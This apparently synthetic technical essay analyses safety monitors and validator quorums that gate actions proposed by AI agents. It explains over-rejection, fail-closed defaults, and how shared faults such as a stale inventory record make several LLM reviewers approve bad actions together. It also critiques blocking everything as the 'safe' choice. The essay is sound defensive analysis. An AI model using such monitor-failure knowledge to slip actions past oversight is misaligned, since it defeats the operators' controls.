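# When a safety monitor rejects everything: over-rejection and safety under correlated failure

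## Why rejecting everything is safe but not good enough

A safety monitor checks each action that an automated system proposes and either accepts it, which lets it run, or rejects it, which blocks it. The system is often a language model with access to software tools, and the action might be sending an email, moving money or shutting down a server. The monitor can be a second model, a set of fixed rules or a person. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a gate or a shield.

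Over-rejection means that a monitor stops actions it should have allowed. In the extreme case, it stops every action, so the system meets any limit on harmful actions but does no work. This can happen when several monitors fail together because they depend on one faulty source. Once their verdicts are worthless, rejecting everything may be the only setting that still meets the limit.

Monitors make mistakes because some rules are hard to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies. It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, it must not send any recipient more than a fixed sum per day, and it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A short program can enforce the daily cap and the revocation exactly, since it only has to keep a running total and remember whether access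 was revoked. Deciding whether text contains personal information takes judgement, and any human or model will sometimes get it wrong.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions an hour. Of these, 900 are good, meaning they comply with the operator's policy, and 100 are bad. In normal operation, the monitor rejects 45 of the good actions and accepts 2 of the bad ones.

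| Normal operation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad actions | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| All actions | 857 | 143 | 1,000 |

The *unsafe acceptance rate* is the share of bad actions that the monitor accepts, here 2 out of 100, or 2%. The *over-rejection rate*, which many sources call the false rejection rate, is the share of good actions that it rejects, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Coverage* is the share of all proposed actions that it accepts, here 85.7%. Ray calls the two error rates the miss rate (the probability of no alarm, given a violation) and the false-alarm rate (the probability of an alarm, given a compliant action).

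The share of accepted actions that are bad depends on the traffic as well as the monitor, so it is a misleading failure rate for the monitor. In the example, 2 of the 857 accepted actions are bad, or 0.23%. If an attacker triples the number of bad proposals to 300, the same monitor, still with a 2% unsafe acceptance rate, accepts 6 of them, and the bad share of accepted actions rises to 0.70%. Coverage also depends on the traffic. In the example it is $0.9(1-r) + 0.1u$, where $r$ is the over-rejection rate, $u$ is the unsafe acceptance rate, and 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of good and bad proposals. Coverage reaches zero only when $r = 1$ and $u = 0$.

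That case is a *complete stop*, a state in which the monitor rejects every action:

| Complete stop | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Bad actions | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All actions | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rejecting everything lowers the unsafe acceptance rate from 2% to zero, the best possible value, but raises the over-rejection rate from 5% to 100%, the worst. Compared with normal operation, it prevents 2 bad actions an hour and blocks 855 good ones that would have run. This can still be worthwhile for an hour or so if one bad action could wipe out a company's customer records, but not if a bad action means a misfiled ticket. The unsafe acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it leaves out the 900 good actions an hour.

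### Denial as the default

Monitors can crash, time out, or return verdicts too uncertain to use, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens in those cases. A *fail-closed* system blocks actions whenever the monitor fails or is uncertain, and a *fail-open* system lets them through. If the monitor in the example goes down for an hour, the fail-open design runs all 1,000 actions, including the 100 bad ones, and the fail-closed design runs none.

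The standard argument for failing closed goes back to a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* reprints and examines the paper's eight design principles. One of these is "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A system built on it refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. An error in a mechanism that grants permission usually causes it to refuse a legitimate user, which people notice quickly, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let the wrong person in, which may never be noticed in normal use. The designers of a large system will also overlook some objects, and refusing access to those does less damage than allowing it.

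Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The example is relevant to monitors because the door denies entry by default but does not deny exit. A door that also denied exit would still keep outsiders out, but it would trap people inside during a fire.

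Saltzer and Schroeder make a good case for refusing a request that no rule covers, but their argument gives much less support to a system that refuses everything for days. They consider refusal the better error largely because someone detects it quickly, and detection helps only if repair follows. Wrongful refusals are probably also harder to detect in automated systems. A person who cannot open a file complains, but a software agent whose action the monitor rejects may try something else, so over-rejection could rise from 5% to 15% without anyone complaining.

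### Safety properties and liveness properties

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on a program into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In the paper's first worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages $n$ always satisfies $0 \le n \le b$, so that neither process adds to a full buffer or takes from an empty one. Two processes that never move a message also satisfy this property, since $n$ stays at zero.

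Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never be in a critical section, such as the code that updates a shared account, at the same time. Lamport observes in his tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies this requirement if no process ever enters its critical section.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the two informal descriptions into definitions. They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that have it. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ goes wrong at an identifiable point:

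$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. After step $i$ the damage is done and no continuation repairs it. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that puts the whole run in $P$:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

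A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite period of inactivity. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a monitored system, the natural pair is "no bad action ever runs" and "every good action eventually runs". The second has the same form as their example of guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets an answer.

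Blocking an action cannot violate a safety policy, which follows by a short induction from how Ray defines a monitor's output. A blocked action becomes a "no-op", a step with no external effect, and Ray judges a run solely by its effects. Before anything has run, the list of effects is empty and no violation has occurred. If the list is free of violations and the monitor blocks the next action, the list does not change, so it is still free of violations. By blocking every proposal, a monitor can therefore satisfy any safety policy over effects that some run can satisfy.

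The argument works only if the policy concerns the actions that run. Alpern and Schneider's list of safety properties includes freedom from deadlock, which forbids a kind of halt. Deadlines raise the same problem. "Every good action runs within ten minutes" is a safety property under their definition, even though it sounds like a liveness property, because it fails at an identifiable moment, when the ten minutes are up. Blocking a good action violates it. These cases don't arise in Ray's proof because its list of effects contains no clock. Ray notes that the list also omits a block's delay, its visibility to the agent, and any retries that follow.

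A liveness requirement with no deadline, such as "every good action eventually runs", is too weak to catch a complete stop in practice. An operator who sees a week of logs in which nothing ran cannot say that the requirement has failed, since the actions might all run next month. To catch a complete stop, a requirement needs a time limit or a ceiling on a measured quantity such as the over-rejection rate.

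Ray calls a monitor *sound* if no stream of proposals ever leads to a violation, *transparent* if it leaves every compliant stream of proposals untouched, and *effective* if it is both. Transparency is another way to state the missing half of the specification, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound but stops being transparent as soon as the agent proposes one compliant action. Effective monitors exist for a large class of safety policies if the checks are perfect. When the checks are fallible, the operator has to trade one kind of error against the other. The monitor in the running example makes 2 bad acceptances and 45 good rejections, so it is neither sound nor transparent.

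A monitor that only accepts or rejects also cannot make good things happen. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor cannot allow the payment and then take it back if no confirmation arrives, and blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. The rest of the system therefore has to determine what happens to a rejected action. This *fallback* may be a human reviewer, a simpler program, a delay, or nothing.

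The same problem occurs in ordinary software checks. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies the checks that decide whether a software agent has finished a task, and calls a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. For example, an agent can pass a vacuous test of a document's citations by deleting the document. "No unsafe action ran" is also a vacuous test of a monitored system, because the system passes whenever no action ran at all.

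### Policies that carry no information

A *degenerate policy* gives the same verdict for every input. The two degenerate policies are rejecting everything and accepting everything, and under both the verdict contains no information about the action.

A proposed action has a 10% chance of being bad before the monitor checks it. In normal operation, a rejection raises that chance to 69%, because 98 of the 143 rejected actions are bad, and an acceptance lowers it to 0.23%. In a complete stop, the monitor rejects all 1,000 actions, 100 of which are bad, so a rejection leaves the chance at 10%. A human reviewer who takes over the rejected actions would then have seven times as many to review, and the verdicts would not help identify the bad ones.

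A complete stop usually comes with a degenerate policy, but it can also happen when the monitor is working well. If every proposal in some hour is bad, a good monitor will reject them all, and coverage for that hour will be zero. The policy is degenerate only if it would also have rejected a good action. An hour's log of uniform rejections can't show whether it would have, but a tester can find out by putting a known good action through the same monitor.

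A monitor can end up rejecting everything even when the procedure that calibrated it works as designed. Ray analyses conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses a sample of known bad actions to set the monitor's cut-off so that the chance of missing a new one stays below a chosen level. The guarantee is valid under its assumptions, but it covers only bad actions, so a rule that blocks everything can satisfy it, as Ray points out.

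Adding more checks can also move a system toward rejecting everything. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when an action must pass a second check as well as the first, wrong acceptances cannot increase but wrong rejections can. They present this as a reassurance about adding a language model as an extra judge, and it is reassuring about safety. It also means that a team that looks only at unsafe acceptances will never see a reason to leave a check out.

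### When inaction does harm

So far we have assumed that rejecting an action does no harm. This is often true. For example, an email that the assistant does not send can usually go out an hour later. But the assumption fails when the proposed action would fix something that is already going wrong.

He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, describe a database that runs on three machines. One of them, the primary, accepts all changes, and the others keep copies. When the primary stops answering, an automated agent proposes a failover, which promotes one of the copies to be the new primary. If the old primary has crashed, the failover restores service. If it is healthy and a network fault has merely cut it off from the agent's probes, the failover leaves two primaries accepting conflicting changes, a condition known as split-brain. The symptom is the same in both situations.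 Blocking the failover protects the data if the network is at fault, but if the primary has crashed, it keeps the database down, along with everything that depends on it. Strict verification also blocked needed repairs in He and Yu's 40-case pilot, where it admitted no unsafe action but none of the 19 repairs that the incidents called for.

Massacci traces the difficulty to an unstated premise in the 1975 principles, that the state a system returns to when it denies a request ("denied access") is safe. This was true of the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, which existed to let people use information. A user who is refused another file keeps the access she already had, and no harm follows. The premise can fail for software that controls physical objects. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack flooded the internet connection of a building's heating controllers. The controllers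 rebooted repeatedly because the connection was still missing, and eventually shut the heating down. Fixing this took a week, in freezing weather, and required a manual disconnection. Massacci asks how much worse it would have been if the software had also refused manual access.

A US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but, as Massacci remarks, does not explain how to choose. The failover case suggests that a general rule is hard to write because the right default depends on the state of the machine, which the monitor cannot determine with confidence.

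### Three reviewers and one record

Because monitors are fallible, organisations often use several. If three monitors each occasionally miss a bad action, the chance that all three miss the same one should be tiny, assuming their mistakes are independent.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database replica, and three language models from three different companies review the proposal. All three check the same inventory record, which is out of date and lists the replica as unused, although customers depend on it. Each model reasons correctly from the record and approves the deletion. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, describe such a case as three votes with perhaps only one witness behind them. The usual engineering defences against faulty or malicious machines do not detect the problem, because none of the reviewers has malfunctioned or broken the voting protocol.

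The stale record is a *shared fault*, one cause that makes several monitors fail at once. This leads to *correlated failure*, in which the monitors go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the record is corrupt for 5% of bad proposals. Each of three reviewers wrongly approves 2% of bad proposals when the record is sound and 90% when it is corrupt, so each has an overall error rate of 6.4%. If their errors were independent, all three would err together on about one in 3,800 bad proposals. With the shared record, they do so on about one in 27, and the record is corrupt in nearly all of those cases.

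He and Yu express the mechanism with a standard identity. Let $F_i$ equal 1 when reviewer $i$ errs, and let $Z$ equal 1 when the shared fault is active. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[F_i \mid Z],\, \mathbb{E}[F_j \mid Z])$$

The first term on the right measures how much two reviewers err together once the state of the record is fixed, and it is zero in the illustration. The second term is positive because a corrupt record raises both reviewers' error rates. A team could therefore test its reviewers on sound data, find no correlation between their errors, and still have reviewers that fail together when the record is corrupt.

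Variety among the reviewers does not remove this term. Three models that read the same corrupted data stream all receive the corrupted data, and two interfaces that query the same database both return its errors. A digital signature on the record does not help much either. As He and Yu note of signed sensor readings, a signature shows where a reading came from and that nobody has altered it since, but a misconfigured sensor's false readings also carry valid signatures. Separate evidence does help. One reviewer might look at network traffic to the replica, another at the signals that services send to show they are running, and a third at the database's own transaction log, so that no single stale entry can mislead all three.

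A shared fault can itself make the reviewers reject every deletion, including the good ones. This happens if the inventory wrongly lists every replica as in use, or if the record becomes unreadable and the reviewers fail closed.

The stale record that makes the reviewers approve too much also leads, less directly, to rejecting nearly everything. During this fault, each reviewer in the illustration approves 90% of bad actions, and even the strictest voting rule, which requires all three approvals, lets through about 73 of the 100 bad actions in an hour. An operator who has promised to keep unsafe acceptances at 2%, and who has only these three verdicts to go on, can keep that promise during the fault only by rejecting nearly everything, including good actions.

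## Voting rules when several monitors fail together

When several monitors review the same action, the operator needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The usual rule sets a *quorum*, the number of approvals an action needs before it runs. A higher quorum blocks more bad actions but also more good ones. If the monitors err independently, there is often a quorum that blocks most bad actions and allows most good ones, even when each monitor is mediocre, but there may be no such quorum if the monitors share a fault.

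### Five checks and an error floor

Suppose five checks vote on every action. Each one rejects a good action 5% of the time and accepts a bad one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least $q$ of the five accept an action is

$$P_q = \sum_{k=q}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,a^k(1-a)^{5-k}$$

where $a$ is 0.95 for a good action and 0.20 for a bad one.

The next case adds a shared fault. On 2% of bad actions, all five checks accept because they rely on the same corrupted record. On the other 98%, they err independently, as before. A bad action then passes with probability $0.02 + 0.98\,P_q$.

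| Approvals required | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass, independent errors | Bad actions that pass, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.67% | 2.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| Complete stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the operator has promised an unsafe acceptance rate of at most 1%. With independent errors, requiring four approvals meets this limit and still lets about 880 of the 900 good actions an hour run. With the shared fault, requiring four approvals lets through 2.7% of bad actions. Requiring five lets through 2.0% and blocks 204 good actions an hour. An action can get at most five approvals, so the only approval-counting rule that meets the limit is one that blocks every action.

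An operator could also discard some approvals at random. If only 49% of the actions with all five approvals run, the unsafe acceptance rate falls just below 1%, and about 341 good actions an hour still run. But this doesn't fix the fault. A bad action that all five checks approve still runs about half the time, which few operators would accept if the action could delete customer data.

Adding more checks does little to stop bad actions if the same fault affects the new checks too. With ten checks and a unanimous vote, the share of bad actions that pass falls only from 2.03% to 2.00%, but the share of good actions that pass falls from 77% to 60%. He and Yu (2026) prove more generally in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that if one event makes enough validators to form a quorum endorse the same bad action, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that event. Adding copies of the same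 validators does not make the event less likely.

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, arrive at a similar floor for software teams in which AI agents write code and a panel of validators checks each stage. They give the chance that all $K$ validators miss a defect as

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \rho p + (1-\rho)\,p^K$$

Here $p$ is the miss rate of one validator, and $\rho$ is the fraction of checks on which the validators share a blind spot, so they all miss the defect or all catch it. Adding validators shrinks the second term but does not change $\rho p$. With $p = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $K = 5$, the formula gives 2.03%, which matches the table's figure for the unanimous vote.

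The fault in the example would be hard to spot in the records of the individual checks. It raises each check's error rate on bad actions from 20% to 21.6%, and the correlation between any two checks' errors is only 0.07.

He and Yu point out that the correlation between pairs of checks does not determine how often many checks err at once. Suppose there is no shared fault, but some bad actions are harder to recognise than others, so each check's chance of wrongly approving a bad action varies smoothly from action to action. If that chance follows a beta distribution with the same average (21.6%) and pairwise correlation (0.07) as in the system with the shared fault, 0.29% of bad actions are accepted by all five checks. Requiring a unanimous vote then meets the 1% target, whereas no voting rule meets it with the shared fault.

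### Conditions for a safe and usable quorum

Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can reach a decision when some of them are broken or malicious. The standard theory, Byzantine fault tolerance, puts a limit on the number of such machines and assumes that the rest apply the rules correctly. He and Yu extend it to validators that follow the voting procedure perfectly and still misjudge the action. They call the extension Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance, and it uses four quantities:

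- $N$ is the number of validators.
- $f$ is the largest number that may be malicious or arbitrarily broken.
- $e$ is the largest number of the remaining validators that will wrongly endorse the same bad action.
- $u$ is the largest number of the remaining validators whose support for a good action will be missing, because they wrongly reject it, abstain, time out or return an unusable answer.

The limits $e$ and $u$ are statistical. The operator chooses a small probability with which reality may exceed each of them, and then estimates the limits from test cases. The theorem says that a quorum $q$ works if

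$$\max\left\{f+e,\ \frac{N+f}{2}\right\} < q \le N-f-u$$

The condition $q > f+e$ provides safety, because a bad action can collect at most $f+e$ approvals. The condition $q \le N-f-u$ keeps the system usable, because a good action can count on only $N-f-u$ approvals if the malicious validators withhold theirs. The condition $q > (N+f)/2$ prevents two conflicting decisions from both reaching a quorum. Under this condition, any two quorums share at least $2q-N > f$ validators, so at least one shared validator follows the procedure and would not sign both decisions.

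The five checks fit this scheme with $f = 0$. In this example, the safety limit is 1% and the usability limit is 5%. With independent errors, more than three checks accept a bad action 0.67% of the time, so $e = 3$. More than one check rejects a good action 2.3% of the time, so $u = 1$. The quorum must be more than three and at most four, so it is four. With the shared fault, all five checks accept 2.03% of bad actions, so $e = 5$ and the quorum would have to be at least six, which means no quorum meets both limits. If the operator relaxes the safety limit to 5%, $e$ returns to 3 and a quorum of four works.

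He and Yu illustrate the same effect with two hypothetical committees of seven validators, of which at most one is malicious. The first is seven copies of a single model with identical prompts. Up to five copies may wrongly endorse the same bad action ($e = 5$), and up to two may fail to support a good one ($u = 2$). Safety requires $q > 6$, so all seven must approve, but usability requires a quorum of at most four, so no quorum meets both conditions. The second committee uses three model families with different prompts and information sources, which lowers $e$ to 2 and $u$ to 1. A quorum of four would now be safe, but the rule against conflicting decisions requires at least five and usability requires at most five, so only five works. He and Yu made up these figures to show the arithmetic, so they are not evidence that mixing model families lowers $e$ this much.

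The system can still run when the interval is empty, but the operator must give up a guarantee. With a quorum of four among the seven copies, one malicious validator and three mistaken ones can pass a bad action. With a quorum of seven, any single validator can block every action, and a malicious one that never votes stops the system completely.

A shared fault can also block every action by preventing checks from voting. Suppose two of the five checks call models from the same provider, and an outage there leaves only three checks able to vote. Under a quorum of four, no action can pass. Under a quorum of three, all the remaining checks must approve, and 86% of good actions run.

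He and Yu prove that a voting rule based only on validators' verdicts cannot always prevent bad approvals if it accepts at least one set of verdicts. Validators could produce that same set by judging correctly or by all making the same mistake, and the rule has to treat both cases alike. To exclude bad approvals, the designer has to add something else, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence about the action, or a measured limit on how many validators err together. The theorem leaves out rules that reject everything because they could never let a good action through. Rejecting everything is therefore the only rule based on votes alone that is safe whatever the validators do.

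Measured limits also go out of date. He and Yu recommend recalibrating about every 30 days and after any change of model. Until recalibration is complete, the system should use a conservative threshold such as $q = N-f$, or send actions to people. But $N-f$ satisfies the usability condition only when $u = 0$, so one wrong rejection can block a good action if the malicious validators withhold their votes. For the seven copies, this threshold would also be unsafe, because one malicious and five mistaken validators can supply the six approvals it requires.

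### Correlated errors and unsafe approvals

In the cases so far, the system stopped completely because the operator insisted on meeting the target or because validators stopped voting. If a fault instead makes validators approve too much, and the operator leaves the quorum unchanged, bad actions run. A simulation in an earlier paper shows how large this effect can be.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a prototype that reviews changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. It selects two, four or seven language-model validators, depending on how much damage the change could do, and gives them roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Each approval carries a weight based on the validator's past reliability and its calibrated confidence, and the weighted sum must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. Validators in critical roles can also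 veto a change.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 500 synthetic scenarios generated from templates covering Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), databases, and access and network security. They set aside 100 scenarios for calibration and excluded the ambiguous ones from the main results. They ran each of the remaining 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios five times.

| Design | Unsafe acceptance rate | Over-rejection rate |
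|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The panel of copies approved slightly more unsafe changes than the single agent did, but the two designs used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The full design approved the change in about 2 of 600 unsafe trials (0.3%). Vetoes account for part of the improvement and raised over-rejection by only half a percentage point. However, if a validator with a veto rejects everything with high confidence, it can block every change it reviews, whatever the other validators decide.

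To study correlated failure, He and Yu resampled the recorded validator outcomes rather than introducing new faults. They used a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool that links several random outcomes while leaving each one's error rate unchanged, and raised the correlation between validators in steps from 0 to 1.

| Correlation | Full design, over-rejection | Full design, unsafe acceptance | Copies of one model, unsafe acceptance |
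|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 8.4% | 21.0% |

In the running example, the bad actions that the full design lets through would rise from one every ten hours to more than eight an hour, while the good actions it blocks would rise only from 27 to 37 an hour. An operator who watched only for blocked work could easily miss the increase in bad actions.

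If the five checks' errors were perfectly correlated, the five would act as a single check, with an unsafe acceptance rate of 20% and an over-rejection rate of 5% at any quorum. With independent errors and a quorum of four, those rates are 0.67% and 2.3%. Unsafe acceptance would rise far more because a strict quorum depends on joint mistakes being rare, and correlation makes them common. Under a unanimous vote, perfect correlation would reduce over-rejection from 22.6% to 5%, because the wrong rejections would fall on the same good actions instead of being spread over many.

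Prifti and colleagues describe a model of software teams that behaves similarly. When the validators catch a defect, the agent tries to repair it, and if the repair fails, work halts until a person decides what to do. In their illustrative example, the agent introduces a defect in 10% of stages, each of three validators misses 20% of defects, and 10% of repairs fail. With independent validators, 0.08% of stages pass on a defect unnoticed and 0.99% halt. With fully correlated validators, 2.0% pass on a defect unnoticed and 0.80% halt. Correlation turns some halts into unnoticed defects and lets through many other defects that the agent would have repaired.

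The prototype also has a defence against correlation that can itself block actions. It will not use a panel if the correlation between any two validators exceeds a set limit, which tightens as the risk grows. If two validators share a model family and there is no good evidence about their errors, the system may assume they are perfectly correlated. If no permitted panel exists, it rejects the change or passes it to a person. A company with access to only one model family could therefore never get automatic approval for its riskiest changes, even when the validators would have judged them correctly.

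The people who designed the system also wrote the scenarios, set the rules for labelling them and produced these results. The paper does not identify the models. The stress test shows how the voting rule reacts to a given correlation between validators' errors, but not how strongly those errors are correlated in practice.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Estimating correlations takes many labelled cases, and a rare shared fault may not appear in any of them. He and Yu, in the paper with the stale inventory record, therefore propose counting the separate faults that would be needed to get a bad action approved. They call this number the structural epistemic cut, or structural cut for short. For a rule that requires $m$ approvals, it is

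$$\kappa = \min\left\{\,|C| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{c\in C} D(c)\Big| \ge m\right\}$$

Here $C$ is a set of possible faults, and $D(c)$ is the set of reviewers that fault $c$ can affect. A reviewer's private mistake counts as a fault that affects only that reviewer, so $\kappa$ is never larger than $m$.

In the inventory example, one stale record reaches all three reviewers, so the cut is 1 whether the rule requires two approvals or three. If the reviewers rely on separate evidence and have no other common cause of failure, the cut is 2 under a 2-of-3 rule and 3 under unanimity. He and Yu prove that a bad approval requires at least $\kappa$ faults, provided that every wrong approval traces back to a listed fault and the dependency map omits no path.

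They then build a gate that uses the cut. If the reviewers vote to reject, the action stops at once. If they vote to approve, the gate uses the logs to work out which sources each reviewer actually used, then computes the cut. The action runs only if the cut reaches a minimum set by the operator.

Suppose the gate requires a cut of at least 2, and all the evidence about database replicas comes from one inventory. Every approval based on that evidence then has a cut of 1, so the gate denies it, even if the inventory is accurate and the reviewers are right. For this kind of action, the gate is a degenerate policy until someone provides another source of evidence or changes the rule.

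Adding reviewers doesn't fix this if the rule still requires only two approvals, because any two reviewers that could pass an action before can still do so, and the same fault still reaches them both. Raising the number of required approvals sometimes helps. If one source reaches three of five reviewers, it can get an action approved by itself under a 3-of-5 rule, so the cut is 1. A 4-of-5 rule raises the cut to 2 because a second source must also fail. But if the first source reaches all five reviewers, the cut is still 1 even when the rule requires all five approvals.

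The cut also depends on how far back the engineers trace the sources. In He and Yu's example, two reviewers use different interfaces, which gives a cut of 2 under unanimity, but the cut is 1 if both interfaces query the same database. They prove that discovering more shared causes can lower the cut but never raise it, and they recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. This is prudent, but it makes the gate more likely to reject. An engineer who traces dependencies far enough will probably find something that every reviewer relies on, such as a cloud provider or a model family. Counting that as a shared cause lowers the cut to 1, so a gate that requires a cut of at least 2 blocks everything.

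The cut also counts faults without accounting for how likely they are. One source that is wrong once in 10,000 cases has a cut of 1, so a gate that requires a cut of at least 2 denies every approval that rests on it. If a rule instead requires approval from two independent sources, each wrong in 5% of cases, the cut is 2 and the gate lets the approval through, even though both sources are wrong together in 0.25% of cases, 25 times as often as the single source. He and Yu state that the cut is not a probability of safety.

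A simulation compared a 2-of-3 rule with a 3-of-3 rule. In the rows below, all three reviewers have the same model label and use either one shared source or three separate sources. The bad-action column gives the results while one source has an active fault.

| Evidence | Rule | Structural cut | Bad actions approved during the fault | RSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 of 3 | 1 | 97.3% | 0.7% |
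| Shared | 3 of 3 | 1 | 74.4% | 12.0% |
| Separate | 2 of 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Separate | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 11.5% |

He and Yu do not spell out the abbreviation RSAR. It is most likely the share of safe actions that the quorum rejects, which fits the numbers well. If each reviewer independently rejects 4% of safe actions, a 3-of-3 rule rejects 11.5% of them and a 2-of-3 rule rejects 0.5%.

On that reading, unanimity is a poor defence against a shared source. In the running example, it would cut the bad actions approved each hour of the fault from 97 to 74, but raise the good actions blocked from about 6 to 108. If the reviewers had separate evidence, the 2-of-3 rule would approve only about 7 bad actions and still block about 6 good ones. Giving the reviewers different model labels but the same shared source changed almost nothing, and the 2-of-3 rule still approved 96.8% of bad actions.

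The simulation contains no language models. Each reviewer is a random draw with a programmed chance of passing on the fault, so the results follow from the assumptions, and He and Yu present them as a check that their code matches their formulas. They have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them. The cuts in the table leave out faults in the model itself. If they included a fault common to all copies of the model, the same-model panel with separate evidence would have a cut of 1, and a gate that requires a cut of at least 2 would deny every approval from that panel.

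### Two-out-of-three voting in industry

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and power stations have faced the same trade-off for decades. Their equivalent of over-rejection is a *spurious trip*, a shutdown when there is no real danger. If any one of three sensors can shut the plant down, a real danger rarely goes unnoticed, but spurious trips are about three times as common as with one sensor. Under two-out-of-three voting, the plant shuts down only when at least two sensors signal danger, so one broken sensor can neither stop the plant nor keep it running through a real emergency. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, two-out-of-three voting reduces the chance of a spurious trip from about 3% to about 0.03%.

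Engineers allow for common causes with a *beta factor*, the fraction $\beta$ of a sensor's failures that comes from causes affecting all the sensors at once. With a 1% failure rate and $\beta = 0.1$, two or more of the three sensors fail together in 0.12% of cases, compared with 0.03% if all failures were independent. Common causes account for 0.10 percentage points of the 0.12%. If the failures are false alarms, as when the sensors share a faulty power supply, they cause a spurious trip, but if the sensors miss a real danger, the plant keeps running when it should stop.

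Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this method to language models, citing the international standard IEC 61508-6. Three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard statements for a substance, and a majority vote decides which statements to keep. The vote can itself malfunction, so they write the failure rate of the whole system as

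$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

where $\theta_V$ is the failure rate of the voting software and $\Phi$ is the chance that at least two models fail. However many models vote, the system cannot fail less often than the voting software does. In their estimates, voting software that fails 5% of the time largely erases the advantage of the vote over the middle-ranked model.

Unlike the simulated quorums, this test used identified models and an external record of the correct answers, but the task was reading documents rather than approving actions. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected the system from the weakest model but did no better than the best model alone. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that the nine substances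 tested, which they did not choose at random, are too few to distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's.

The one failed vote happened after a call to the middle model was lost. The two remaining models then had to agree on every statement, and one had left a statement out. A panel of monitors with the same rule would become much stricter whenever one member went offline. If each monitor wrongly rejects 5% of good actions, a 2-of-3 vote blocks about 7 of the 900 good actions an hour. With one monitor offline and both others required to approve each action, the panel blocks 88.

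## Score thresholds when a shared fault removes the signal

Voting rules combine yes-or-no verdicts. Many monitors instead give each action a risk score, such as an estimated probability that it is bad, and accept the action if its score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad actions but also more good ones, just as raising a quorum does. An operator can adjust a threshold in much finer steps than a quorum of five, and so can usually find a setting that meets the safety limit and keeps the system useful, but a shared fault can leave no such setting.

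### Chow's reject option

The option of declining a case comes from research on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated the task as statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. If a rejection is penalized less than an error, a machine that declines unclear characters can do better than one that always guesses. Later authors usually cite Chow's 1970 paper for what is now called Chow's rule.

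*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as a theorem that a classifier should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the classifier names a class only when that class is more than 80% likely, and otherwise rejects the case. A monitor needs only one cut-off, because it blocks an action both when it judges the action harmful and when it cannot tell. It accepts the action when the probability of harm is below 0.2 and rejects it otherwise.

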